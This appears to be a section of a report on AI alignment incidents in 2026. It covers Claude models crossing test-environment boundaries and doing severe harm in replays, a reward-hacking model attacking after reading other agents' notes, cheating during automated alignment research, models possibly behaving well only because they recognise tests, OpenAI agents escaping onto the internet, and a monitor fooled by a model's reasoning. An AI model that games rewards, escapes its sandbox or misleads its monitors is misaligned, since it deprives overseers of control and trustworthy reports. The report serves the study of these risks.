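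How readily agents follow one another may depend on their training. In Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, a model could find notes from other agents explaining how to carry out the attack. None of the production models Anthropic tested did so, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to be more willing to hack rewards attacked in 38% of runs. The model also had a task it could not complete honestly, so this was not a direct test of imitation. The agents in the four Claude incidents worked alone, so those incidents don't show how the models would behave in a group.

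### Leaving alignment research to AIs

Failures can also accumulate from one generation of AI to the next if developers rely on today's models to align their successors. Early signs suggest that models can do useful alignment work. Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude fixed all ten of the failures it worked on, and then tried to cheat 2.4% of the time. If that were the rate per experiment and the experiments were independent, a project of 100 experiments would have about a 91% chance of including at least one attempt to cheat that people would have to find.

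When a failure can be measured, an AI doing research can try many methods and keep whichever scores best. There is no such score for deciding which research is worth doing or for interpreting an ambiguous result. Anthropic's study of the four incidents relied heavily on language models to classify what its models said and did in the replays. Its researchers designed these classifiers and read outputs that the classifiers flagged, but there were too many outputs to check them all by hand. The researchers warn that some classifiers may be badly designed or calibrated, and they have more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. If a classifier shares a flaw with the model it is judging, people may not notice the flaw in either one.

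Whether relying on AI researchers is dangerous depends on how many flaws survive each generation. As a simple model, suppose each generation adds one hidden flaw and inherits a fraction r of its predecessor's. With r = 0.5 the number of flaws settles at 2, and with r = 0.9 it settles at 10. If r is 1 or more, because flawed researchers pass on every flaw or create further ones, the number grows without end. Automated researchers may be able to lower r for known failures, but finding hidden flaws requires judgement about what to look for, and nobody has measured r for those.

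### Found, published and fixed

Defenders of leaving early failures to engineers can point out that people found these problems, published them and started to fix them. After the first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for others and found none as severe apart from the four. It also arranged for METR to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new measures, including monitors that halt a run when a model probes the boundary of its test environment. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety.

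Anthropic also thinks that leaving out certain training exercises about boundaries probably contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. These included tasks where the only rewarded response is to accept that an obstacle makes success impossible. Anthropic had trained versions with and without the exercises, and released the one without them, which staff had found more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. A later version trained with a wider set of the exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

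Newer models behave better than Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both newer models still did severe harm more often than the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). In coding tasks that a model could not complete without crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These rates are imprecise, and they are probably higher than in ordinary use because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

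It is also unclear why the newer models improved. Whenever they did severe harm, they first said that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. They might behave better in these tests because they are better aligned, or because they recognise when they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right. METR (2026) had already suggested in March that models' awareness of testing may have weakened Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. Cotra similarly argues that training may simply have taught the models to do well on published alignment benchmarks.

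The record on finding failures is also mixed. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. During the incident, one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same biased reasoning misled both the model and the monitor, so a monitor that reads the model's reasoning could fail exactly when people need it.

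AI companies have sometimes published information late or incompletely. According to a list of criticisms quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic sent Congress a letter attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals, and later walked it back. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that OpenAI's agents began escaping onto the internet in May, that the company gave no public account until the end of July, and that this account understated what had happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster.

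Anthropic calls the summer's incidents "valuable warning shots" and believes current training methods can probably address the specific faults they exposed. It also considers the robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved problem. evhub (2025) took a similar position a year earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, judging most current language models pretty well aligned but remaining very worried about future ones. On that view, success in correcting weak models is encouraging but doesn't settle what will happen with strong ones.

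Even with weak models, correction did not always come before the next failure. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 took place in January 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs before its first disclosure in July but missed a set of transcripts, and the January incident came to light only in August. By then, three later models had broken into real systems during tests from the same supplier.
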